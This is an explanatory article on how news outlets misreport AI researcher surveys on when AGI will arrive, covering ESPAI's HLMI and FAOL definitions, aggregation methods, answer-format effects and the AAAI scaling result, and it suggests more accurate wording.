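# How the news media report AI researcher surveys on when AGI will arrive

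## The surveys behind the headlines and how they produce a year

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys of experts on when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach human level, the earliest from 1972. News stories usually call that point artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. Survey writers use other names too, and their definitions differ. The largest of these surveys, and the usual source of the dates in the news, is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016.

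PYMNTS, a news site that covers the payments industry, ran a typical headline: *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The article gives 2047 a 50% probability and points to a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published in October 2025. The figure is in its abstract and in an appendix table, which covers two milestones, two probabilities and three rounds of the survey, and lists 1,714 respondents for the 2047 figure.

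The year 2047 is when a curve averaged from 1,714 people's answers, collected in October 2023, reaches 50% for one particular milestone. The PYMNTS headline keeps only the year and the word "could". VentureBeat's headline on the same survey includes the 50% chance, so lack of space doesn't really explain the omission. Both outlets mention 2,778 researchers, which is correct for the survey as a whole, but AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions, and about a thousand respondents did not contribute to the 2047 figure.

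### The surveys that reporters quote

ESPAI has company, and stories often mix its numbers with those of other polls. These are the ones a reporter is likely to meet, roughly in order of fieldwork:

- Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled several groups in 2012 and 2013, among them people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Their milestone was a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

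- Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported the first ESPAI. In May and June 2016, 352 researchers answered, out of 1,634 who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The questions covered human-level AI, the automation of particular jobs and the social effects of both.

- Zhang and colleagues went to authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences, mostly in autumn 2019. They received 524 responses, of which 289 went into the main forecast. It gave an even chance by 2060 that machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

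- AI Impacts repeated ESPAI in 2022 with 738 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 with 2,778 from six publication venues. The paper behind the 2047 figure reports both rounds. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, which that paper does not cover, so anyone quoting 2047 is quoting answers from 2023.

- The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025, AAAI (2025), with a survey of 475 people alongside it. According to The Decoder, 67% of them worked in academia and 53% in North America. The result that traveled furthest, in TechSpot among other places, is that 76% thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. That is an opinion about a method, and no date follows from it.

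- The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned the same panel repeatedly since 2025, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050. The definition covers non-physical work only.

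- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey of AI researchers in the online newspaper *Digital Journal* on November 7, 2026. More than half of those questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This is a policy preference, and a reporter cannot use it to update a forecast.

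For LEAP, the institute also questioned superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Their median year was 2047. The match with ESPAI is a coincidence, because the superforecasters' year assumes that AGI will arrive this century and concerns a different milestone.

### What AI Impacts asked

The 2047 figure is for a milestone called high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to set aside tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the year is when somebody could build such machines, whether or not anybody uses them. They also had to assume that science continues without major disruption, which presumably excludes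 a world war.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues based their definition on the older one from Müller and Bostrom but made it stricter. Machines had to beat people at all tasks and do so more cheaply, whereas the earlier survey asked for typical human performance in most professions. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues pointed out that surveys with an easier definition should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates.

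The survey's other milestone is full automation of labor, or FAOL. An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. The jury exception and the instruction about feasibility also apply here. AI Impacts put the HLMI question to some participants and the FAOL question to others. In 2023, the HLMI question received 1,714 usable answers and the FAOL question received 774.

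For either milestone there were two ways of answering. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has both under the names that the papers also use:

- In the fixed-probabilities format, the respondent sees three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and says how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach each.

- In the fixed-years format, the respondent sees three periods and gives the chance that the milestone arrives within each. For HLMI the periods were 10, 20 and 40 years. For FAOL they were 10, 20 and 50, a discrepancy that goes back to a mistake in an earlier round.

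A random half of the participants got each format and kept it throughout. The format made a large difference to the answers, even though both formats collect three points on the same probability curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw 2023 answers. Asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance, the median respondent said in 20 years. Asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median respondent in the other half said 30%. When Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues computed a 50% year for each format separately, they got 2040 with fixed probabilities and 2057 with fixed years. The published year, 2047, combines the answers from both formats. Nobody has established which format gives better forecasts.

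### From three answers to one year

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. The two are fairly close for most everyday quantities, but not for forecasts of this kind, because some people answer "never". AI Impacts entered "never" as 100,000,000 years in the 2023 data. In Adamczewski's tables, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years. About 875 people answered in that format, and four entries of "never" are enough to produce such a mean.

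Averaging people's years therefore doesn't work. AI Impacts instead averages their probabilities for each year. Each person supplies only three points, so AI Impacts draws a curve through them to fill in the other years. This curve, called a cumulative distribution function, shows the chance that the milestone has arrived by each future year. It starts at zero and never falls, so AI Impacts throws out answers in which the probability falls over time.

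Three invented respondents, all answering in 2023, show the rest of the procedure:

- Ada has the fixed-probabilities format. Her answers are 3 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 10 years for 50% and 23 years for 90%.

- Ben has the fixed-years format. He gives a 20% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 85% within 40.

- Cleo, like Ada, has fixed probabilities, but her answers are 30, 100 and 230 years.

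The next step is to fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the scale. A computer varies both until the curve runs as near as possible to the person's three points, which here means making the sum of the squared gaps in probability as small as it can. The invented answers are convenient ones, and a shape of 2 suits all three people. With that shape the chance of arrival within t years is

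F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/s) × e^(−t/s)

where s is the scale: 6 years for Ada, 12 for Ben and 60 for Cleo. Each curve passes within about one percentage point of the person's answers.

Then comes the averaging. For every year, the computer takes the three probabilities, adds them and divides by three:

| Years after 2023 | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 20% | 1% | 24% |
| 20 | 85% | 50% | 4% | 46% |
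| 22 | 88% | 55% | 5% | 49% |
| 23 | 90% | 57% | 6% | 51% |
| 40 | 99% | 85% | 14% | 66% |

The last column is the aggregate forecast. It crosses 50% between 22 and 23 years out, so the 50% year is 2045. The same method, applied to 1,714 people instead of three, produced the 2047 figure.

The three respondents' own 50% years are 2033, 2043 and 2123. The median of those years is 2043 and the mean is 2066, so the aggregate forecast of 2045 matches neither. Writers sometimes call the aggregate 50% year the "median" forecast, which is correct if they mean the midpoint of the averaged curve but can mislead readers into thinking that half the experts chose an earlier year and half a later one.

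The 50% year is also fairly insensitive to how extreme an outlying answer is. If Cleo had written "never" three times, her curve would stay at zero, and the 50% year would be only about a year and a half later. The far end of the forecast would change much more, because with one of the three people at zero, the average could never exceed 67%. At the near end, the people who expect AGI soonest have the most influence, so a low-probability date can depend largely on a minority of respondents. The average reaches 10% a little over five years out, when Ada's curve is at 22%, Ben's is at 7% and Cleo's is almost at zero.

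Two steps in the procedure are open to argument, and the first is the gamma curve. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through three points, and Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses he examined. One respondent had given a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve was at 99.98%. Yet when he substituted curves that pass exactly through all three points, the aggregate forecast barely changed.

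The choice of average matters more. Adamczewski rated its effect on the aggregate curve as high, though he was very unsure that his own preference, the median probability in each year, was better than the mean. The 50% year can be less sensitive than the rest of the curve. Zhang and colleagues kept the gamma curves but combined them by taking the median shape and the median scale across respondents. For the 2016 ESPAI answers, their method gives a 50% year of 2058, while the original method gives 2061. They also found that their method produces a steeper curve, so the 10% and 90% years in one paper are not closely comparable with those in the other.

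For 2023, Grace and colleagues published these years, using gamma curves and the mean probability:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 |

HLMI and FAOL sound much alike, but their 50% years, 2047 and 2116, are 69 years apart. Adamczewski reran the analysis with new code and the same kind of curve and average. He again got 2047 for HLMI but got 2110 for FAOL, so 2116 is not reliable to the exact year.

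## Saying which question the year answers

A reporter who writes that experts expect AGI by 2047 has made two choices without telling readers. The first is to use the date for HLMI and leave out FAOL, whose 50% year is 69 years later. The second is to replace the survey's term, HLMI, with the more familiar "AGI", which doesn't appear in the question that produced 2047.

### What "AGI" and "human-level" change

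Most readers probably take AGI to be about thinking, and reporters tend to define it that way. *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, Landymore's article on the technology site Futurism, defines it as general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* defines it as the point where machines learn at least as effectively as people. Neither definition includes manual work or cost.

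HLMI includes both physical and intellectual tasks. Grace and colleagues also asked for dates for 39 narrower tasks, including installing the wiring in a house, and "every task" has to cover that as well. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a long critique on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz called HLMI a very high bar because it covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones, and the machines have to be cheaper as well as better.

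So 2047 is a date for something harder than what most people mean by AGI, at least if respondents followed the definition. A researcher could expect software that outthinks everybody by 2035 and still put HLMI at 2060, because they think good robots will take longer to develop or cost too much. "AGI by 2047" would then make that researcher sound more cautious than they are. Leaving the condition about science out of a headline probably has the opposite effect, making the date look earlier than the respondents' unconditional view, though nobody has measured either effect.

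"Human-level" has a different problem. A machine that beats human workers at every task is well above human level, since no person is good at everything. But Grace and colleagues use "human-level performance" in the heading that covers both HLMI and FAOL, so an editor who uses the phrase is following the paper, though it needs a definition close by. PYMNTS uses "Human-Level Intelligence" in its headline and defines it correctly in the body, mentioning both the lower cost and that the date is for feasibility.

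LEAP, unlike ESPAI, does use the term AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panelists a detailed definition, which differs from HLMI on almost every point:

| | HLMI in ESPAI | AGI in LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, physical work included | Non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Share of those tasks | All | At least 90% of the economically useful ones |
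| Whom the machine must beat | "Human workers" | A professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 performance |
| Cost | Below that of human workers | Up to five times that of equivalent human labor |
| Availability | Somebody could build it | On the market |

A program that did all office work superbly but couldn't wire a house could count as AGI in LEAP but not as HLMI. The same is true of a program that cost three times as much as the people it outperformed. LEAP's definition is stricter about availability, because it requires a product. If a laboratory could build machines that met the HLMI definition but chose not to sell any, HLMI would have arrived, but AGI as LEAP defines it would not.

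LEAP's bar looks lower overall, but its experts' median year, 2050, is slightly later than ESPAI's. Calling both events AGI would make the two surveys seem to agree. The institute's article also has a shorter definition in a footnote, which requires the system to beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks and sets no limit on cost. The full definition in the body is the one to quote.

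### The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations

The distance between HLMI and FAOL isn't a quirk of the 2023 survey. The 50% years from three rounds were:

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The LessWrong post *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* explains why this is odd. Katja Grace, the lead author of the 2023 paper, meant "task" broadly enough that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so HLMI cannot arrive before FAOL, yet the forecasts put HLMI decades earlier.

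AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, so the FAOL group is unlikely to have contained more skeptics by chance. The difference in answers presumably comes from the questions. Grace and colleagues offer three possible explanations.

The gap may be a framing effect, in which people answer differently when the same thing is worded differently. Respondents may think of a "task" as something small and well defined, like folding laundry or translating a page, where researchers have watched machines improve, while "occupation" may make them think of a person with responsibilities and difficult customers. This is a guess about what respondents pictured, though, and "framing effect" is mostly a label for the gap until somebody shows which words produce it.

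Another possible explanation is the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which AI Impacts attached only to HLMI. Respondents who worry about a war or an economic collapse could have ignored those risks in their HLMI answer and included them in their FAOL answer. That would make FAOL later, as observed, but it is hard to explain a 69-year gap this way. If the HLMI curve is at 80% in 2116, lowering it to FAOL's 50% would require respondents to assign, on average, a three-in-eight chance to a disruption that delays full automation past that year. Some AI researchers may be that pessimistic, but the paper doesn't estimate how many.

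The order of the questions may also matter. People in the FAOL group first gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and give a date for that, before they reached the FAOL question. Someone who has just given a date for the hardest job to automate they can think of can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs together. The HLMI group had no such exercise and may never have thought of a hard case.

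If this last explanation is right, the FAOL answers are arguably the more considered ones. Mowshowitz instead takes 2047 as roughly what the researchers think, and says 2116 means little except in comparison with answers to the same wording in other years. He argues that machines able to outperform people at everything would not leave some occupation beyond automation for another 69 years. That is a good reason to think the two dates cannot both be right, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

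The earlier date has some weak support. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each answer concerned a single area, and the projection didn't account for any acceleration.

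None of the three explanations is established, because the 2023 survey did not test them separately. Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." Everyone who got the FAOL question was asked about occupations first and was given no assumption about science. To find the cause, AI Impacts would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by asking some people the FAOL question without the occupations and others the FAOL question with the HLMI question's assumption about science.

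A story should print both dates. If there is room for only one, the HLMI date is defensible because more than twice as many respondents answered that question. But a reader who sees only 2047 won't know that a very similar question, put to the same pool of researchers, produced 2116.

### Why the gap is not a delay in adoption

PYMNTS printed both dates and explained the difference by saying that full automation in 2116 highlights "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". This sounds plausible because new technology usually takes a long time to spread, so an editor without the questionnaire at hand would probably not question it.

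The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" also applied to full automation of labor (FAOL), and the FAOL definition ends by repeating the point with the phrase "machines could be built". In principle, FAOL could arrive while every truck driver and surgeon still has a job. The year 2116 is therefore not a forecast of when work will disappear, and the gap between 2047 and 2116 can't be the time society needs to adopt the technology.

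The two dates also come from separate groups of respondents. A writer who reports that machines will be able to do everything by 2047, and every job 69 years later, is combining the two groups' answers into a sequence that no researcher in the survey described.

Some respondents may have ignored the instruction. Mowshowitz suggests that the answers might differ because people expected humans to bar AI from at least one job, or expected someone to go on working. If so, PYMNTS would be right by accident about what respondents were thinking, but its article presents a hypothesis about people misreading the question as something the survey found. One sentence would correct this: "A separate question, about when machines could do every occupation, gave a 50% date of 2116, and the survey team does not know why the answers differ."

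### Seventeen years from the answer format

Even for HLMI alone, the year depends on how AI Impacts asked the question. The fixed-probabilities format produced a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years after the survey, while the fixed-years format produced a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years after it.

Grace and colleagues also found later dates with fixed years in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. PYMNTS called it a dramatic shift when the HLMI date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the two formats differ by 17 years within one survey. The format doesn't explain that shift, because both surveys pooled the two formats. Even the fixed-years format's 34 years in 2023 was less than the pooled figure of 37 years from 2022. But a reporter who compared one format's result from one survey with the other format's result from another could report a misleading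 trend.

The paper gives the effect of a question's wording as a reason to trust its own forecasts less. If seemingly unimportant changes to a question change the answers so much, even the aggregate answer to any one version is not an accurate guide.

The pooled year, 2047, was 24 years away, a little less than the midpoint of 17 and 34, because it comes from averaging the two groups' probabilities, not their years. For 2047, the fixed-probabilities group's forecast is above 50% and the fixed-years group's is below.

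Pooling is a sensible compromise as long as nobody knows which format works better. But the researchers didn't converge on 2047, so phrases like "researchers agree on 2047" or "the consensus date" are unfounded. These details don't belong in a headline. In a longer story, one sentence giving both 2040 and 2057 would help readers judge how firm the number is more than several adjectives would.

### What the 76% result is about

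News stories about AGI dates often include a figure from the 2025 AAAI report, usually to show that researchers are less excited than executives. In the survey summarized in the report's AGI chapter, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches", that is, adding computing power and data, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Washington think tank Brookings reproduced these phrases almost exactly in *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, which is the safest way to report the result.

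Other outlets changed the wording. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows "current AI approaches" to language models, though the article also gives the broader wording. Live Science made the same substitution in its body text. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* changed "unlikely" to "will not be sufficient". That is a bigger change than it looks, because a person can call something unlikely and still give it a one-in-three chance. In an ESPAI question about explaining AI decisions, the answer option "unlikely" stood for a chance of 10–40%, though AAAI's respondents may have meant something else by the word.

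Some writers turned the result into a forecast. The Ukrainian site Mezha rewrote the Gizmodo story as *Researchers warn* and put in the headline that AGI is "still a long way off". In *Startups and academics clash*, a story from the news agency AFP, Barfield (2025) quoted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic on how near AGI is, then cited the survey on the skeptics' side. The sentence about the survey is accurate, and Barfield fairly connects it to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who had said that scaling up language models would not get us to human-level AI. But the contrast with the executives' dates doesn't work, because the 76% answered a question about a method rather than a date.

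Someone who believes that scaling alone will fail could still expect AGI at any date. A researcher who thinks that one idea is missing and will be found within two years would answer "unlikely", and so would a researcher who thinks that ten are missing and the last will take until 2100. An executive who expects AGI soon from a combination of scale and new techniques might also give that answer. To learn about timing, AAAI would have needed to ask how long it will take to develop whatever else is needed.

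Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, still used the figure to support the idea that one forecaster's later date was part of a wider reassessment, although by then, October 2026, the survey was at least 19 months old. Voss also wrote that the respondents were "pointing to" diminishing returns in hardware and training data. But in the body of the same story, Voss attributes the hardware argument to Tim Dettmers, a researcher who made it in December 2025, nine months after AAAI published the survey.

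Reporters also often turned the 76% result into a verdict on spending. In Landymore's headline, most AI researchers say that the industry is pouring billions into a dead end. Live Science wrote that most of those polled believe that tech companies have reached a dead end and that money won't get them out of it. The 76% result doesn't measure views on spending. Investment in today's systems could be very profitable without ever leading to AGI, if enough people pay for what the systems can already do.

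The opinion about money came from an interview. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organize the report, told Live Science that AI companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. Thomas Dietterich, another contributor, told the same reporter that the industry was making a big bet. He said that big technological advances had often taken 10 to 20 years to show large returns, and that some of the startups would probably be "wildly successful". Their views are rather different, and a reporter can quote both, but the 76% figure doesn't measure support for either.

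Live Science also supported the dead-end reading with signs of stagnation, including that OpenAI had not released its rumored GPT-5. OpenAI has since released both GPT-5 and GPT-6. Voss, whose story is skeptical throughout, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in September 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. So the evidence of stagnation is out of date, but that alone doesn't show that the 76% were wrong. Developers have added new techniques as well as scale, and it's unclear which of those techniques respondents would have counted as current approaches.

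The denominator also needs care. Gizmodo wrote "76% of 475 respondents", and most outlets wrote something similar, but AAAI let people choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. Most of the percentages in the ethics chapter, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, fit a group of 160. The number who answered on AGI may therefore be well below 475, and the people who chose that topic may hold stronger views on it than the rest. The wording "76% of those who answered, in a survey of 475 people" is correct however many answered.

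RTInsights covered the same survey under the headline *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. That reading has some support too, since 70% opposed a halt to AGI research, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. But "wrong path", "a long way off", "dead end" and "cautious optimism" can't all be the finding. They are writers' characterizations, and the phrase about scaling up current approaches is short enough to use instead.

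### Wording that names the event

The easiest way to avoid the trouble with "AGI" in a headline is to say what the machines would do. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* did this in early 2024, though it rounded the wait down to 20 years. With the year in place, a headline for the 2023 ESPAI result could be:

> 50% chance by 2047 that AI can beat humans at every task: survey

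This has 64 characters, exactly as many as the PYMNTS headline. "Can" indicates that the date is for what is possible, and "every task" keeps the bar where the survey put it. The lower cost and the assumption about science have to wait for the first paragraph:

> AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey collectively gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, it will be possible to build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, as long as nothing seriously disrupts science.

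If the desk insists on "AGI" for the sake of search engines, it can go into the body, next to an explanation of how the survey's milestone differs. The body is also the place for the other date:

The survey did not ask about "AGI". Its milestone covers physical work as well as thinking, which makes it harder to reach than AGI as many companies and researchers define it. The date also varied from 2040 to 2057 depending on the form in which people gave their answers. Other participants were asked when machines could do every occupation, and they collectively gave a 50% chance by 2116. The authors do not know why that date is so much later. Both questions were about what machines could do, not when employers would use them.

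For the AAAI result, the headline should name the method and leave out any hint of a date:

> Most AI researchers in survey doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI

In the first paragraph there is room for the actual phrase and for the right denominator:

A scientific society for AI surveyed 475 people in 2025. Of those who answered a question on AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

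And if the story also quotes somebody's AGI date, the body needs a sentence to keep the two apart:

> The result concerns one route to AGI. Researchers who doubt that route may still expect AGI soon by another route, or may not expect it for many decades.

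## Giving the year with its uncertainty

The 2023 ESPAI forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which leaves a 50% chance that it won't exist by then. The phrase "experts expect AGI by 2047" leaves out the second half. People who expect something by a certain date think it will probably have happened by then, but the forecast treats both outcomes as equally likely. An editor can test such a headline by reversing it. Hardly anyone would print "Experts expect no AGI by 2047," yet the data support it equally well.

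Besides the 10% chance by 2027, Adamczewski used the original method to work out two more points on the same curve, 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. The four points divide the forecast like this:

| When HLMI becomes possible | Chance |
|---|---|
| By 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 to 2031 | 10% |
| 2032 to 2047 | 30% |
| 2048 to 2110 | 30% |
| After 2110, or never | 20% |

2047 isn't the most likely year either. The years from 2028 to 2031 average 2.5 percentage points of probability, those from 2032 to 2047 slightly under 2, and those from 2048 to 2110 about half a point, because the later half of the probability is spread over a much longer time.

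### How the first survey became "45 years"

The 2016 forecast was lopsided in the same way. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. The BBC, Newsweek, The Economist and many others covered the paper. Altmetric, a company that counts online mentions of research, ranked it the 16th most discussed article of 2017.

Some articles presented a 50% chance by a given year as a definite date. The trade site AI Business opened its story by saying the survey had "revealed" that AI will be able to beat humans at everything by 2060, and mentioned the 50% only in the next paragraph. Government Technology's *How soon will artificial intelligence beat humans at our own game?* gave the answer as "in about 45 years". The World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) also has a headline that implies a date. The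 article kept the 50% for tasks but dropped it for jobs, telling readers that experts believed all jobs would be automated in 120 years.

The paper's abstract made these mistakes easy. It uses "50% chance" once to cover both all tasks and all jobs, and a hurried writer can apply it to the tasks alone. The sentence before that lists dates with no probability, such as 2024 for translating languages and 2031 for working in retail. AI Business repeated several of these forecasts as things machines will do by those dates. According to a chart caption later in the paper, those dates also mark a 50% chance, but a reporter who reads only the abstract can't know this.

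Some readers objected to a much firmer prediction than the survey had made. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post at Utrecht University, disputes researchers' prediction, reported in New Scientist, that AI would outperform humans on every task around 2060. It argues that some tasks, such as writing good poems, will always remain for people. According to the post, Elon Musk thought the date was too late and named 2030 to 2040. But the survey had given a 10% chance by 2025 and left half the probability for dates after 2061 or for "never".

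### Doubt, disagreement and sampling error

A range of dates can describe how unsure each researcher is, how much researchers differ from one another, or how precisely the survey measured their average. News stories tend to merge these. The raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated help to separate them. These are from the people who had the fixed-probabilities format:

| Chance of HLMI | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile |
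|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| 90% | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |

Reading down the median column gives an idea of people's own doubt. The typical answer was 5 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance, which is a span of 45 years. (The column doesn't belong to one person, since whoever gave the middle answer in one row may not have done so in the next.)

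The figures across the middle row show how much these respondents disagree. About 15% put the even chance 7 years away or less, by 2030, and about 15% put it 50 years away or more, in 2073 or later. People at either end may be quite sure of their forecasts, so "researchers are unsure" doesn't describe this difference.

The table does not include sampling error, which is how much the average might have differed if other, similar researchers had answered. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues estimated it by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample from the respondents, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average curve. It does this 10,000 times, and the band containing the middle 95% of results in each year is the 95% confidence interval.

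The band around the 2023 curve is narrow because the survey had 1,714 respondents. A reader of the chart could easily mistake the band for the range of dates that experts consider plausible. Adamczewski points out that a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

The band was also narrower in 2023 than in 2022. In the chart's caption, Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, "not respondents’ predictions converging". As a rule of thumb, sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many as the 2022 survey, so its band would be about half as wide even if respondents disagreed just as much.

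A 95% confidence interval measures sampling error, not a 95% chance that HLMI will arrive within it. If every AI researcher had answered, the sampling error would be zero, but the arrival date would be about as uncertain as before.

The average curve combines each respondent's doubt with disagreement between respondents, and readers can't separate the two by looking at it. An average of 50% could come from a thousand people who each say 50%, or from five hundred who say 0% and five hundred who say 100%. The answers on FAOL were fairly close to the second case. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. Few researchers considered full automation by 2100 a toss-up, so it would be better for a reporter to write that they are split. He found no such division on HLMI, though the answers still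 differed a lot. Some of the spread comes from the two answer formats rather than from disagreement between people.

Reporters understate disagreement on other questions too. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a short profile of the survey's lead author, acknowledges that researchers' views vary widely but adds that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the survey, 70% of the 1,329 people who answered that question wanted society to prioritize such research more than it did. The other 30% thought the current level was right or too high. The paper's abstract called this "broad agreement", and VentureBeat called it "strong consensus". Each wording is only slightly stronger than the one before, but TIME's "all agree" leaves out the 30%.

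Even the 70% had not endorsed unlimited safety work. Grace and colleagues also showed some participants Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Fifty-four percent called this at least a very important problem, but participants did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

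In the same profile, TIME wrongly wrote that the 10% chance by 2027 came a decade earlier than in the previous survey. The 10% year had moved by two years, from 2029. The 50% year had moved by 13 years, so the writer may have attributed that change to the 10% year by mistake. A story that gives several years has to keep each one next to its own percentage, including when it compares surveys.

### What the choice of method does to the year

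Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers includes a 50% year of 2073, which is 26 years later than the published one. A reporter who comes across both numbers might conclude that the date depends mostly on the statistics. It doesn't, or at least the middle of the forecast doesn't:

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
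| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

For the last row, Adamczewski used the more flexible curves and the median probabilities mentioned earlier, and pooled the answers on HLMI and FAOL with equal weight.

The choice of curve and how he measured its fit had little effect. Using the median changed the results more, but mainly at probabilities far from 50%. When he used the new curves and the median but kept the two questions separate, the 50% years were very similar to the published ones. Nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes from mixing in the FAOL answers. Because the difference again depends on the choice between two questions, a reporter shouldn't present 2073 as a statistical correction of 2047.

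The averaging method also affects the rest of the range. A forecast based on medians climbs more steeply than one based on means, because the minority who expect HLMI soon raise the mean in the early years and the doubters lower it in the later ones. The pooled forecast can therefore reach 80% in 2103, earlier than the forecast from either question does with the original method.

The 50% year is the steadiest part of the forecast, but it gives readers little information by itself. The 20% and 80% years are more informative, though they depend more on the method. They are still worth printing if they come from the same analysis as the 50% year and the story doesn't treat them as exact.

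Some forecasting researchers recommend another way of averaging, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The ordinary mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 3.2%. If the second person changes the 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the probability from the geometric mean falls to about 1%.

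Many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the whole result under this method, so Adamczewski tried it with the extreme answers trimmed. The ordinary mean behaved roughly as if every probability below 10% had been raised to 10% and every one above 90% lowered to 90%, which he considered a drastic adjustment. Whether the adjustment is a bad one depends on how seriously one takes researchers who claim to be 99.9% sure about what will happen in the 2040s.

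He advises against reducing the survey to the single year by which the chance reaches 50%. He would give two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and he says that rounding them to 2050 and 2100 loses nothing of value. Where there is room, he would add how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

Giving two points is good advice. Pooling the questions is more debatable, and Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in it. He argues that people will spread a single number regardless, and that publishing one for each question lets them pick. Of 20 papers he checked that cited the survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He also notes that the survey already pools the two answer formats, which produce different dates as well.

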